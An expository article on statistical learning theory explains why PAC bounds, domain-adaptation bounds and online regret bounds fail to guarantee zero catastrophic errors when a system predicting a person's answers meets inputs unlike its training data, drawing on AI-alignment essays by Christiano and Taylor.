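# Why standard learning guarantees fail for high-stakes prediction when the test data differ from the training data

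## Predicting people when one error can be irreparable

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule fitted to past examples will also do well on new ones. Some of its best-known theorems assume that the new examples resemble the old. Others drop that assumption but limit only the total error over a long run. Either kind of guarantee is often enough for a film recommender or a phone's autocomplete, but neither is enough when the inputs change after training and a single wrong output can do irreparable harm.

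Predicting what a person would say can be a task in which one error is irreparable. A system receives a question and predicts the answer that a particular person would give. Other people or machines then act on that prediction without consulting the person, who has time to answer only a tiny share of the questions. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as their operators intend, took up the problem in the mid-2010s. One of them, Paul Christiano, had proposed schemes that use predictions of human judgement to control AI. He wrote in *Active learning for opaque predictors* that even if such a scheme worked with perfect predictions, someone would have to study how errors affect it. Even the best possible algorithm makes errors, because past observations do not generally determine the next one.

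### A hundred thousand questions, one answer

Christiano gives a numerical example of the problem in *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, published on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that carried many early essays on alignment. Each day the system answers 100,000 questions, and the person has time to answer exactly one of them. A day is bad if even one of the system's predictions is not acceptably good, and the aim is to have as few bad days as possible.

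One bad answer can ruin a day's work because other answers depend on it. In Christiano's example, a user wants to estimate how many prime numbers are 100 binary digits long, and does so by asking how many begin with 10, how many of those begin with 101, and so on. If the system gives an absurdly large number for the primes that begin with 100100, the error can carry through the sums and make the final estimate worthless.

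Christiano assumed a strong predictor and measured its quality by log loss. If the predictor gave probability *p* to the answer that the person actually gives, its loss is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of ten. He assumed that some algorithm, GoodEnough, makes acceptable predictions, and that any predictor whose expected log loss over a day is within one bit of GoodEnough's does too. On any sequence of data, the total log loss of the system's own algorithm, Predict, exceeds GoodEnough's by at most ten bits.

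If the person answers one question a day, picked at random, a lifetime limit of ten bits can still allow 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years of them. On a bad day, the expected loss of Predict exceeds that of GoodEnough by at least one bit, but that bit may fall anywhere among 100,000 questions, so on average only a hundred-thousandth of it falls on the checked question. Whether a cleverer choice of question does better is a separate problem. Christiano also required any solution to work when the errors are adversarial, meaning they may fall wherever they do the most damage.

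### The terms of the guarantees

A predictor is any rule that takes an input, such as a question, and outputs an answer or a probability for each possible answer. Training uses examples, here questions paired with the person's real answers, to choose one rule from a set of candidates called the hypothesis class. The class may be a handful of hand-written rules or every possible setting of a neural network's weights. A loss function, such as log loss, scores each prediction against the true answer. The simplest loss function for yes-or-no questions assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.

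Theorists model the training questions as coming from a probability distribution P, and the questions met in use as coming from a distribution Q. Most guarantees assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. P and Q are then the same, and no question depends on earlier ones. Christiano kept this assumption for simplicity, so the mix of questions never changes in his original set-up, and the million bad days result only from the scarcity of checks.

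In practice the mix of questions does change. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift, and the kind of shift matters. Suppose the training questions concern household budgets, and a month later the system starts to receive questions about a flood. The person would have answered the flood questions the same way a month earlier, so this is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the input *x* changes but the distribution of the answer *y* given *x* stays the same. Suppose instead that the person loses a job and comes to think differently about debt. The same question now has a different correct answer, and the old examples reflect views the person no longer holds. A theorem about covariate shift does not cover this case, because the distribution of *y* given *x* has changed.

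Covariate shift alone is a difficult problem, because the training data may not determine the right answers for the new inputs. A talk by Jessica Taylor in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group on AI risk, gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of house cats and dogs. People know that wild cats are cats, but it may be impossible to infer this from the training pictures. A classifier can also reach high accuracy by using the wrong feature. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells a case that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich described from his own laboratory. The laboratory had made microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart with remarkably high accuracy by using the size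 of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day. It would have remained highly accurate on new slides from the same days.

Guarantees also differ in what they assume about the hypothesis class. The realizable setting assumes that some hypothesis in the class is always right. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and requires only that the learner come within a small margin ε of the best hypothesis in the class, even if that hypothesis is bad. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) describes this as a change that "shifts the goalposts". Realizability is a strong assumption for a model of a person, because some hypothesis would have to match the person on every question. In the MIRI talk, Taylor objected that the true model of the world will not be among the hypotheses, since they "need to fit in your head". Christiano was willing to assume a lot about GoodEnough,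 but not that it predicts the human perfectly. Yet an agnostic guarantee is of little help when every error counts. If the best hypothesis in the class is wrong on one question in a thousand, a learner that matches it exactly still makes about 100 errors a day in Christiano's example.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a hypothesis class is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose we want to predict whether a person would find a room comfortable at a given temperature, and the hypothesis class consists of all intervals, with each rule answering yes inside its interval and no outside. These rules can label 15 and 25 degrees in all four possible ways, because some intervals contain both temperatures, some contain neither, some contain only 15, and some contain only 25.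 If we add 20 degrees, no rule can answer yes at 15 and 25 but no at 20, because any interval that contains 15 and 25 also contains 20. The same problem arises with any three temperatures, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2.

A class of rules with a low VC dimension cannot fit every labelling of a large set of points, so a good fit counts as evidence. Rules that answer yes wherever a sine wave is positive have only one adjustable number, the wave's frequency, but they can produce every labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points, so their VC dimension is infinite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the classical theorem that, for yes-or-no questions, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, in both the realizable and agnostic settings. PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") means that, with high probability over the training sample, the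 learner outputs a rule whose error on fresh examples *from the same distribution* is small, or in the agnostic case close to the smallest that the class allows.

Standard learning guarantees apply only when the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Suppose a person has been asked whether a thousand rooms between 18 and 22 degrees are comfortable, and said yes every time. If we assume that the comfortable temperatures form an interval, which is a very simple hypothesis class, we can safely predict the answers to new questions in that range. But the intervals from 17 to 23 and from 10 to 35 both fit the data perfectly, and they give different predictions for a room at 30 degrees. More answers from the original range will never distinguish between them.

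### Two demands

A high-stakes predictor must therefore do well on inputs unlike its training data, as well as have a low error rate on familiar ones. It must also never make a catastrophic error, meaning one so harmful or irreparable that even a single occurrence is unacceptable.

*Conservative classifiers* gives a deliberately extreme example of an unfamiliar input. A system that learned to make moral judgements from human judgements about ordinary problems has to judge whether to tile the universe with tiny smiley faces. The theorems that bounded its error on ordinary problems don't apply to this question. Using a system can also cause less exotic shifts in its inputs. Taylor and colleagues give the example of spammers, who rewrite their messages in response to spam filters. Similarly, once people rely on a system that predicts a person's answers, they may ask it questions they would never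 have asked that person.

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Distribution shift is much less of a problem in this setting. The system may behave poorly for a while after the inputs change, but retraining corrects it and the total harm stays small. A situation is no longer low-stakes once the system could do damage before the next retraining that is large compared with everything at stake.

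Handling distribution shift and avoiding irreparable errors are separate demands. A low-stakes system can survive repeated shifts, and Christiano's 100,000 questions produce bad days even without a shift. The combination is worst because errors are most likely on unfamiliar questions, where past checks are also least informative. In *Active learning for opaque predictors*, Christiano drew a slightly different distinction, between bad predictions that persist because the situations in which they occur almost never come up for checking and a small number of bad predictions with catastrophic consequences. He thought the persistent errors were more important and more fundamental, and hoped that a method for finding them might later expose the catastrophic ones before they did any harm.

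Taylor and colleagues wanted theorems of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and conceded that this may seem extreme by the usual standards of machine learning. They also judged the usual assumptions, a very simple hypothesis class or i.i.d. test data from a distribution available in training, far too strong for the general case. The problem is difficult mainly because it requires a stronger guarantee than usual from weaker assumptions.

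### The goal in "Reliable prediction"

Arbital's *Reliable prediction* holds that most settings in statistical learning theory, including PAC learning and online learning, do not give good enough bounds for realistic high-stakes use. In online learning, examples arrive one at a time in any order, and the theorems bound the learner's total loss. *Reliable prediction* instead sets the goal that predictors should either reliably predict verifiable facts, such as human behaviour over a short time scale, or "indicate when their predictions might be unreliable". In the motivating case, a powerful but not especially dependable system predicts human answers to yes-or-no questions. People use its predictions where they are likely to be reliable. Elsewhere the system abstains, and the person's real answer becomes new training data. "Knows what it knows" learning turns this idea into a formal game.

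A predictor can trivially avoid errors by never answering, so the difficulty is answering often enough to be useful. If a system received 100,000 questions a day and a human answered one of them, abstaining on only 1% would leave 999 questions a day unanswered.

The copy of the text on GreaterWrong, a mirror site, shows a last edit on 24 March 2016 by the user "jessicat". This is very probably Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI at the time and was first author of the 2016 research agenda on the same questions. The first version may be somewhat older.

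*Reliable prediction* justifies choosing short-term human behaviour only with the word "verifiable". Christiano supplied an argument in Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*. Suppose developers want a system that answers questions to which nobody knows the answer, but can train it only on questions they can already answer. Many different models fit those examples equally well, including one that outputs the truth and one that outputs whatever the developers believe. If they can obtain no example that separates the two, they cannot test which one the system has learned. Conversely, Christiano writes, "if you can test something, you can train it". Developers can test a prediction of what a person will say this afternoon by asking the person this afternoon. The true answer and the person's answer also no longer differ, because the person's answer is what the system has to predict. A short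 time scale also gives the person little time to change, which keeps the target nearly fixed.

In Christiano's example, each of the 100,000 predictions can be checked, but 99,999 of them go unchecked on any given day, and a guarantee has to cover those too.

Such a guarantee would also be about what the person would say, and people can be wrong. Taylor and colleagues still thought the target worth having. They considered it a plausible goal for an AI system to act as a trusted human would after some time to think, because success would leave things no worse than if that human had the system's capabilities. They described the technical task almost as Christiano did. Given a large body of questions that one person has answered, the task is to train a system with some statistical guarantee that it will eventually and robustly answer new questions as that person would. They were unsure how far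 this could go. To imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to build than a system trained to do the engineering directly.

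## PAC bounds and what remains of them when the test data change

A PAC guarantee is a bound on how many examples a learner needs before its error rate is probably small. The simplest version has a short proof, one step of which holds only if the test data come from the training distribution.

### The bound for a finite class

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, derive the bound for a finite hypothesis class H in the realizable setting, where at least one rule in H answers all the training examples correctly. The learner receives *m* examples, each drawn independently from P, and chooses any such rule. It may choose a bad rule that answered all *m* examples correctly by luck.

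Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule answers a random question correctly with probability at most 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it answers all *m* correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. The probability that at least one of them survives is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, |H|e^(−ε*m*). This is at most δ if

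*m* ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, every rule that fits the data has an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ allows for the chance that the sample is misleading. In the textbook's example, someone on an island where 70% of papayas are tasty happens to taste only bad ones and concludes that all papayas are bad.

Suppose H contains a million rules and δ is 0.01. Then ln|H| is about 13.8 and ln(1/δ) about 4.6, so *m* must be at least 18.4/ε. An error rate of 1% requires about 1,840 examples, which a person who answers one question a day would supply in five years. But a system that answers 100,000 questions a day, as in Christiano's example, would make 1,000 errors a day at that rate. Reducing the expected number to 0.01 errors a day requires an ε of one in ten million, and therefore about 184 million examples, which would take half a million years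 to collect at one answer a day.

Even then, the limit of 0.01 expected errors covers only one day of predictions. Over a year, the same ε allows 3.65 expected errors. To reduce that to 0.01, the learner would need about 67 billion examples.

The other two quantities in the formula, |H| and δ, affect the number of examples much less, because they enter only through their logarithms. If H contained a trillion rules instead of a million, the 1,840 examples would become about 3,220. If we wanted δ to be one in a million, they would become about 2,760. Realistic classes can still require many examples because they are so large. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all predictors that a C++ program of at most a billion bits can implement. This class is finite, but ln|H| is about 690 million, so the formula gives 69 billion examples for an error rate of 1%.

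Many classes are infinite, including the temperature intervals of the previous section. For these, the VC dimension *d* does the work of ln|H|. In the realizable setting, the number of examples that a learner needs is proportional to

(*d* + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, settled an old open problem by proving that this many examples are enough. Researchers already knew that no learning algorithm can work with fewer, up to a constant factor, so a better algorithm cannot remove the 1/ε. If some kind of question makes up a fraction ε of the inputs, it takes roughly 1/ε examples to include even one.

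Learning can take more examples in the agnostic setting. To come within ε of the best rule in the class, a learner may need a number of examples proportional to (*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε². With ε at one in ten million, 1/ε² is 100 trillion. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study the case where every question has one fixed answer but no hypothesis matches all the answers. This is a reasonable model of a person with settled views whom no rule in the class describes perfectly. They find that if there is a limit to the number of inputs on which any two rules in the class can disagree, the number of examples needed grows only as 1/ε, times a factor that depends on this limit and on *d*. If there is no limit, as with temperature intervals, the 1/ε² remains.

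### Where the proof needs P and Q to be the same

When we bound a bad rule's chance of survival in the proof, ε is the rate at which *training* examples expose its mistakes, but in the conclusion ε is the rate at which the chosen rule makes mistakes *in use*. These rates are equal only if the training questions and the later questions come from the same distribution. If a rule is wrong only on questions that never occur under P, no training example can expose its mistakes, and it survives with probability 1 however large *m* is.

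Questions that are rare in the training data cause nearly as much trouble as absent ones. Suppose that questions about floods make up 1 in 10,000 of the training inputs, but half of the new ones after a wet autumn. A predictor that gets every flood question wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 0.0001 under P, a hundredth of the 1% we asked for above, but an error rate of 0.5 under Q. The training sample probably contains no evidence of the problem, since 1,840 training questions have an 83% chance of including none about floods.

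The error rate can rise further if an adversary chooses the inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it, so that the classifier is wrong every time. A natural change can have a similar effect. In their example, a system that learned to spot abnormal lung scans before 2019 may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes, because its training data contained none.

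### Density ratios

One way to rescue the guarantee is to limit how much more common any input can become. The density ratio *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) compares the probability (or probability density) of an input *x* under Q with its probability under P. Suppose that this ratio is never larger than some number W, and that the shift is a covariate shift. The error rate of a rule *h* under Q is the total probability that Q gives to the inputs on which *h* is wrong. Each of these inputs is at most W times as likely under Q as under P, so

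err_Q(*h*) ≤ W × err_P(*h*).

In the flood example, the ratio is 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000 for flood questions and about one half for all the others. The bound is therefore 5,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5, which is exactly the predictor's error rate under Q. To guarantee an error rate of ε under Q with this bound, the learner must reach ε/W under P, so it needs W times as many examples. In this example, the number of examples needed rises from 184 million to about 920 billion.

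The ratio is infinite if Q gives some probability to inputs that never occur under P, such as when every training room was between 18 and 22 degrees and some later rooms are at 30. The bound then gives no information, even if only one later room in a million is at 30 degrees.

The ratio can also grow without limit when every input is possible under both distributions. Suppose training temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 1, and later temperatures follow the same curve with its mean shifted to 21. Even with this mild shift, the density ratio is about 1.6 at 21 degrees, 90 at 25 degrees and 13,000 at 30 degrees, and it keeps growing as the temperature rises. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) observes that unbounded ratios are quite common, although most earlier theory assumed bounded ones, and finds that how the ratio behaves in its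 tails is crucial for controlling error.

If the tails are thin enough, a weaker bound still holds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, err_Q(*h*) is at most the square root of the product of err_P(*h*) and the average of *w*² under P. In the temperature example, that average is about 2.7, so an error rate of one in ten million under P guarantees an error rate of at most about 1 in 1,900 under Q. That is acceptable for most purposes, but it allows about 52 errors in 100,000 predictions, and our target was 0.01.

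Someone who knows the density ratio can also use it in training and weight each example by *w*(*x*), so that the weighted sample resembles Q. This doesn't always help. In the simulations of *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, estimators that ignored the shift sometimes beat estimators that corrected for it, even when the correction used the true ratio. When some weights are very large, a few examples can determine the result.

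### The domain-adaptation bound

Bounds based on density ratios are often too pessimistic, because the ratios reflect every difference between P and Q, including those that do not matter for any rule in the class. Suppose the training thermometers report only whole degrees and later ones report only half degrees, such as 18.5 and 19.5. No reading occurs under both distributions, so the density ratio is infinite. Yet an interval that fits the whole degrees will probably do well on the half degrees too.

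Domain adaptation is the study of learners that have labelled data from one distribution and must predict well on another. Its best-known bounds compare P and Q only through the rules in H. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the classic version, and Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced a measure of the difference between P and Q, called discrepancy, that also works for other loss functions. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, states a recent form of the bound, which holds for any rule *h*:

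err_Q(*h*) ≤ err_P(*h*) + λ + disc(*h*).

- The training error err_P(*h*) is the error rate of *h* on the training distribution. Labelled training data are enough to estimate it.
- The joint error λ is the smallest value of err_P(*f*) + err_Q(*f*) for any single rule *f* in H. It is small only if one rule does well on both distributions.
- The discrepancy disc(*h*) compares *h* with every other rule *f* in H. It is the largest amount by which *h* and *f* disagree more often on test inputs than on training inputs. Nobody needs to know the correct answers to calculate it.

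The proof uses the rule that attains λ, which we call *f\**. If *h* is wrong on a test input, then either *f\** is also wrong or *h* and *f\** disagree. So err_Q(*h*) is at most err_Q(*f\**) plus the rate at which *h* and *f\** disagree under Q. By the definition of discrepancy, that rate is at most disc(*h*) higher than their rate of disagreement under P. Whenever they disagree under P, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement under P is at most err_P(*h*) + err_P(*f\**). Since the two errors of *f\** sum to λ, combining these bounds gives err_Q(*h*) ≤ err_P(*h*) + disc(*h*) + λ.

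In the room example, suppose the learner chose the interval from 17 to 23 degrees, and half of the new rooms are at 30 degrees while the rest are like the old ones. The training error is 0, and so is λ if the person's true range is an interval. The interval from 10 to 35 agrees with the learner's choice on every training room and disagrees on every room at 30 degrees, so the discrepancy is 0.5. The bound therefore allows an error rate of 0.5. The actual error rate is 0.5 if the person likes rooms at 30 degrees and 0 otherwise.

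The discrepancy is useful because it gives a warning before anyone relies on the predictions. The number of inputs needed to estimate it depends on the VC dimension of H, but even with enough inputs, the calculation can be very hard. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that computing such distances takes exponential time even for halfspaces, which are rules that split the inputs with a straight line or flat plane.

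### Why nobody can measure λ without test labels

The joint error λ cannot be estimated from the learner's data, however much there is. It includes the error of *f* on the test distribution, so it depends on the correct answers to the test questions, which the learner doesn't have. Suppose two people gave identical answers to all the training questions but would give opposite answers to every new one. The learner would have the same training questions, training answers and unanswered new questions in both cases, yet λ may be 0 for one person and close to 1 for the other.

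Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023) note in *Best-Effort Adaptation* that some alternatives to λ avoid one of its drawbacks but contain terms that depend on the best rule for each distribution, and these terms cannot be estimated either.

Reducing the discrepancy can increase λ. One popular method trains a neural network to represent its inputs so that training and test inputs look alike. But the network can achieve this by discarding information it needs to answer correctly, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that this kind of alignment can increase λ while it reduces the discrepancy. Stavropoulos makes the same complaint about methods that reweight the training data to reduce the discrepancy. They can increase λ by an arbitrary amount, and the user won't see the increase.

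### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming covariate shift, the most popular assumption, does not let an algorithm do without λ or the discrepancy. Their learner receives any number of labelled examples from the training distribution and any number of unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. It must come close to the best error rate that any rule in H achieves on the test distribution.

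One theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ do not together guarantee a low error rate on the test data. For any learner and any amount of data, there is a task that meets both conditions but on which, with probability at least one half, the learner's error rate is at least one half. In the rooms example, suppose that all the new rooms are at 30 degrees. One possible person is comfortable from 17 to 23 degrees and another from 10 to 35. Covariate shift holds for both, since neither changes their mind, and λ is 0 for both, since an interval describes each person's comfort perfectly. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so it must treat the two people the same way. Whatever it predicts at 30 degrees is right for one person and wrong for the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

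The other theorem shows that covariate shift and a small discrepancy are not enough either. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and H consists of threshold rules, which output yes below some cut-off and no above it. In a row of closely spaced points, the odd-numbered points are the training inputs and the even-numbered points are the test inputs, as with the whole and half degrees above. The discrepancy is tiny because no threshold can separate the odd points from the even ones. The correct answer at every odd point is no. If the correct answers at the even points are also all no, λ is 0, and if they are all yes, λ is close to 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because each point has only one correct answer. The learner again receives the same data in both cases, even though the correct test answers are opposite.

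A person's answers about temperatures probably don't alternate like this. But ruling out such alternation in general means assuming that one simple rule covers the old and new inputs, which is the assumption that λ is small, and covariate shift does not imply it. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues add that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input will hardly ever appear in both samples, and then almost any pattern of answers is consistent with covariate shift. This applies to questions in ordinary language. Most questions a system receives will not match any training question word for word, so it helps very little to know that the person would answer an identical question the same way.

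If the discrepancy and λ are both small, a learner can succeed by choosing the rule with the fewest training errors, even without the covariate shift assumption.

The same paper shows that reweighting can either reduce or increase error. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes everywhere except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is no. The best threshold is 0.85, which is wrong only on the last 5% of the inputs. Now suppose all the test inputs lie between 0.95 and 1. A learner that reweights its examples uses only the training answers in that range, which are all yes, and moves its threshold up to 1. This reduces the error rate from 1 to 0 if the test answers are yes, but raises it from 0 to 1 if they are no. The unlabelled test inputs are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether reweighting will help. The second case breaks covariate shift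 in this simple version, but the paper restores it by interleaving training and test points, as in the odd and even example.

Stronger assumptions help only partly. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assumed that the two distributions are very closely related and that some rule in a small class is always right on the test distribution. Even then, the total number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. However, most of these examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are often easy to collect, and the number of labelled examples needed again depends on the VC dimension in the usual way.

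### What shift multiaccuracy improves

The obvious way to use the domain-adaptation bound is to find a rule *h* that does nearly as well on the training data as any rule in H. Its error rate on the test data is then at most opt + λ + disc(*h*), where opt is the lowest training error in the class. The impossibility theorems show that λ is necessary, but Stavropoulos showed in November 2026 that the opt term can be avoided.

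The new bound uses the shift multiaccuracy error. To calculate it, we take each rule *f* in H, find how often *h* disagrees with *f* on the test inputs, and subtract how often *f* was wrong on the training data. The error is the largest of these differences. If it is small, *h* rarely disagrees on the test inputs with any rule that did well in training. Calculating it takes training labels and test inputs but no test labels, so the learner can estimate it and try to make it small.

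Shift multiaccuracy gives a better bound because the proof doesn't use the training error of *h*. As before, err_Q(*h*) is at most err_Q(*f\**) plus the rate at which *h* and *f\** disagree on test inputs. By definition, that rate is at most err_P(*f\**) plus the shift multiaccuracy error. The two errors of *f\** add up to λ. Known algorithms can find a predictor *h* whose shift multiaccuracy error is at most disc(*h*) plus a small ε, so err_Q(*h*) is at most λ + disc(*h*) + ε.

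These predictors may need to randomize their answers. Suppose a person has said yes to a question nine times out of ten, and H contains only two rules, "always yes" and "always no". "Always yes" has the fewest training errors, whereas a multiaccurate predictor answers yes with probability 0.9. If the person starts saying no every time, "always yes" is always wrong and the random predictor is wrong 90% of the time. Here λ is 0.9, so the random predictor's error equals λ, while the error of "always yes" exceeds λ by 0.1, which is the value of opt.

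The example also shows how modest the gain can be. In the worst case, which the bound covers, the random predictor is still wrong 90% of the time, and that is not safe. Better protection against the worst case can also mean more errors in an ordinary one. If the person does not change, the random predictor has an error rate of 18%, compared with 10% for the simple rule.

The improvement is at most a factor of two, because λ includes the training error of some rule in H and is therefore at least as large as opt. In the realizable setting, opt is 0 and the bound does not improve. For high-stakes prediction, the main difficulty is still λ. To get an error rate of one in ten million from this bound, λ must be below one in ten million, and we cannot check this without test labels. Stavropoulos also proves that the shift multiaccuracy error of *h* is exactly the largest amount by which its test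 error can exceed λ, over all possible answers to the test questions. So for a given predictor, no better bound of the form "λ plus something" can hold for all the answers the person might give.

Stavropoulos applies the measure to learners that may reject a test set when they cannot certify their own accuracy. These learners can be very slow. For halfspaces in *d* dimensions with normally distributed training data, a broad family of algorithms needs time that grows at least as fast as *d* to a power proportional to 1/ε, over the range of ε that the proof covers.

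### Bounds for large language models

The bounds above are hard to apply to modern language models even without a shift. If we count every setting of a model's weights as a hypothesis, ln|H| is about 44 billion for a model with 4 billion 16-bit weights. Unless the training set is enormous, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is no better than a trivial statement such as "the error rate is at most 100%".

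Researchers now avoid this problem by compressing what the model has learned. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) study a 4-billion-parameter model that learns from tasks whose answers a program can check. They train a teacher model in the usual way, then train a student to imitate it. The student can differ from the original model only through a very small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. Describing the student to someone who has the original model therefore takes few bits, and this number of bits, multiplied by ln 2, replaces ln|H| in the bound.

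Zhu and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using about 440,000 to 2.5 million tasks in each area. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. If that gap stayed the same, a student that made no errors on the sampled tasks would still have a guaranteed accuracy of only 89–94%, which allows at least 6,000 errors in 100,000 predictions. Because the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, reducing it from 6% to one in ten million would require about 360 billion times as many examples.

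Even a non-vacuous bound can guarantee very little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound on the log loss of GPT-2 Small, an early language model that predicts the next token, or piece of text. The model's measured loss was 7.37 bits per token, and random guessing would give 15.62. With 200,000 calibration examples, the bound guaranteed a loss of at most 14.84 bits, which is only slightly better than random guessing. With 32,000, the limit rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than random guessing.

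The bounds of Zhu and colleagues still assume i.i.d. data, so every training task must be drawn independently from one distribution, and the tasks met in use must come from that distribution too. Some other work relaxes this assumption, but not in a way that helps with new inputs. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) does not require the tokens in a document to be independent, but its bound covers only a new draw of the next token in contexts that the model saw in training. A similar guarantee for a model of a person would cover only questions the person had already answered, in case they answered differently a second time.

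Zhu and colleagues give a version of their bounds for a new distribution, but it needs correct answers from that distribution. If the model was chosen without using those answers, the penalty for its complexity disappears, and the remaining uncertainty depends only on the number of new answers. This amounts to testing the model on the new questions. They write that without such answers, their bounds fail when the domain changes.

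## Online regret bounds and the errors they permit

The bounds in the previous section depend on the distribution the questions come from, so they fail when that distribution changes. Theorems about online learning assume no distribution and hold for every possible sequence of questions, including one that an opponent chooses to make the learner fail. But they assume that the learner finds out the right answer after each prediction, and they limit only the total number of errors, not where in the sequence they occur.

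### Learning one question at a time

*Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) describes the standard model of online learning. In each round, the learner receives a question, predicts the answer, sees the true answer and suffers a loss. The questions may follow a fixed pattern, arrive at random or depend on the learner's earlier predictions.

Without further restrictions, no learner can guarantee even one correct prediction, because an opponent can wait for each prediction and then declare the opposite answer correct. The learner also does badly compared with very simple rules. If the hypothesis class contains only "always yes" and "always no", one of the two is right in at least half of the T rounds, so the learner makes at least T/2 more errors than the better rule. Shalev-Shwartz attributes this result to Cover. Theorists avoid it either by assuming that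 some rule in the class is always right, or by letting the learner randomize its predictions and making the opponent fix each answer before the random draw.

### The halving algorithm

If some rule in a finite class H is always right, the learner can keep a list of the rules that have made no errors so far. Following an arbitrary rule from the list is a poor strategy because each mistake may eliminate only one rule, so the learner may make |H| − 1 mistakes before it finds the right one.

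The halving algorithm takes a majority vote of all the rules on the list. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the listed rules were wrong, and the algorithm deletes them. After M mistakes, the list therefore contains at most |H|/2^M rules. It always contains at least one, because the correct rule never leaves it, so

M ≤ log₂|H|.

With a million rules, the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it receives. The PAC bound for the same rules required 1,840 examples for an error rate of 1%, and errors could still continue at that rate indefinitely. The halving bound needs no δ because there is no random sample that could be misleading. If questions about floods first appear after ten years, the learner may get some of them wrong, but those mistakes count towards the same 19.

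All 19 mistakes may also come after ten years without an error, as soon as the flood questions arrive. The learner can delete wrong rules only when it sees the true answer. In Christiano's example, the person answers one question in 100,000, picked at random. The bound of 19 then applies only to the mistakes that these checks reveal, so the expected total can be as high as 1.9 million.

### Littlestone dimension

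For some classes, a learner can make far fewer than log₂|H| mistakes. Suppose each rule outputs yes for exactly one input and no for all the others. A learner that predicts no until its first mistake will make at most one, even if there are a billion rules, because that mistake identifies the rule. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner while at least one rule in the class still fits all the answers.

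To find the Littlestone dimension, we draw the opponent's strategy as a tree. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, use a class of four threshold rules as an example. Suppose each rule sets the warmest room temperature a person finds comfortable, at 21, 22, 23 or 24 degrees. The opponent first asks whether 23 degrees is comfortable and gives whichever answer the learner did not predict. If the true answer is no, the limit is 21 or 22, and the opponent asks about 22. If it is yes, the limit is 23 or 24, and the opponent asks about 24. The learner is wrong again, and exactly one rule still fits both answers. This tree has two levels of questions, and every path through it ends at a rule in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of levels that such a tree can have, which here is 2.

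If one of the rules is always right, Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension of the full set of rules. Like the halving algorithm, it keeps a list of the rules that fit every answer so far. For each new question, it splits the list into the rules that say yes and the rules that say no, and it predicts the answer of the group with the higher Littlestone dimension. Each mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining list by at least one.

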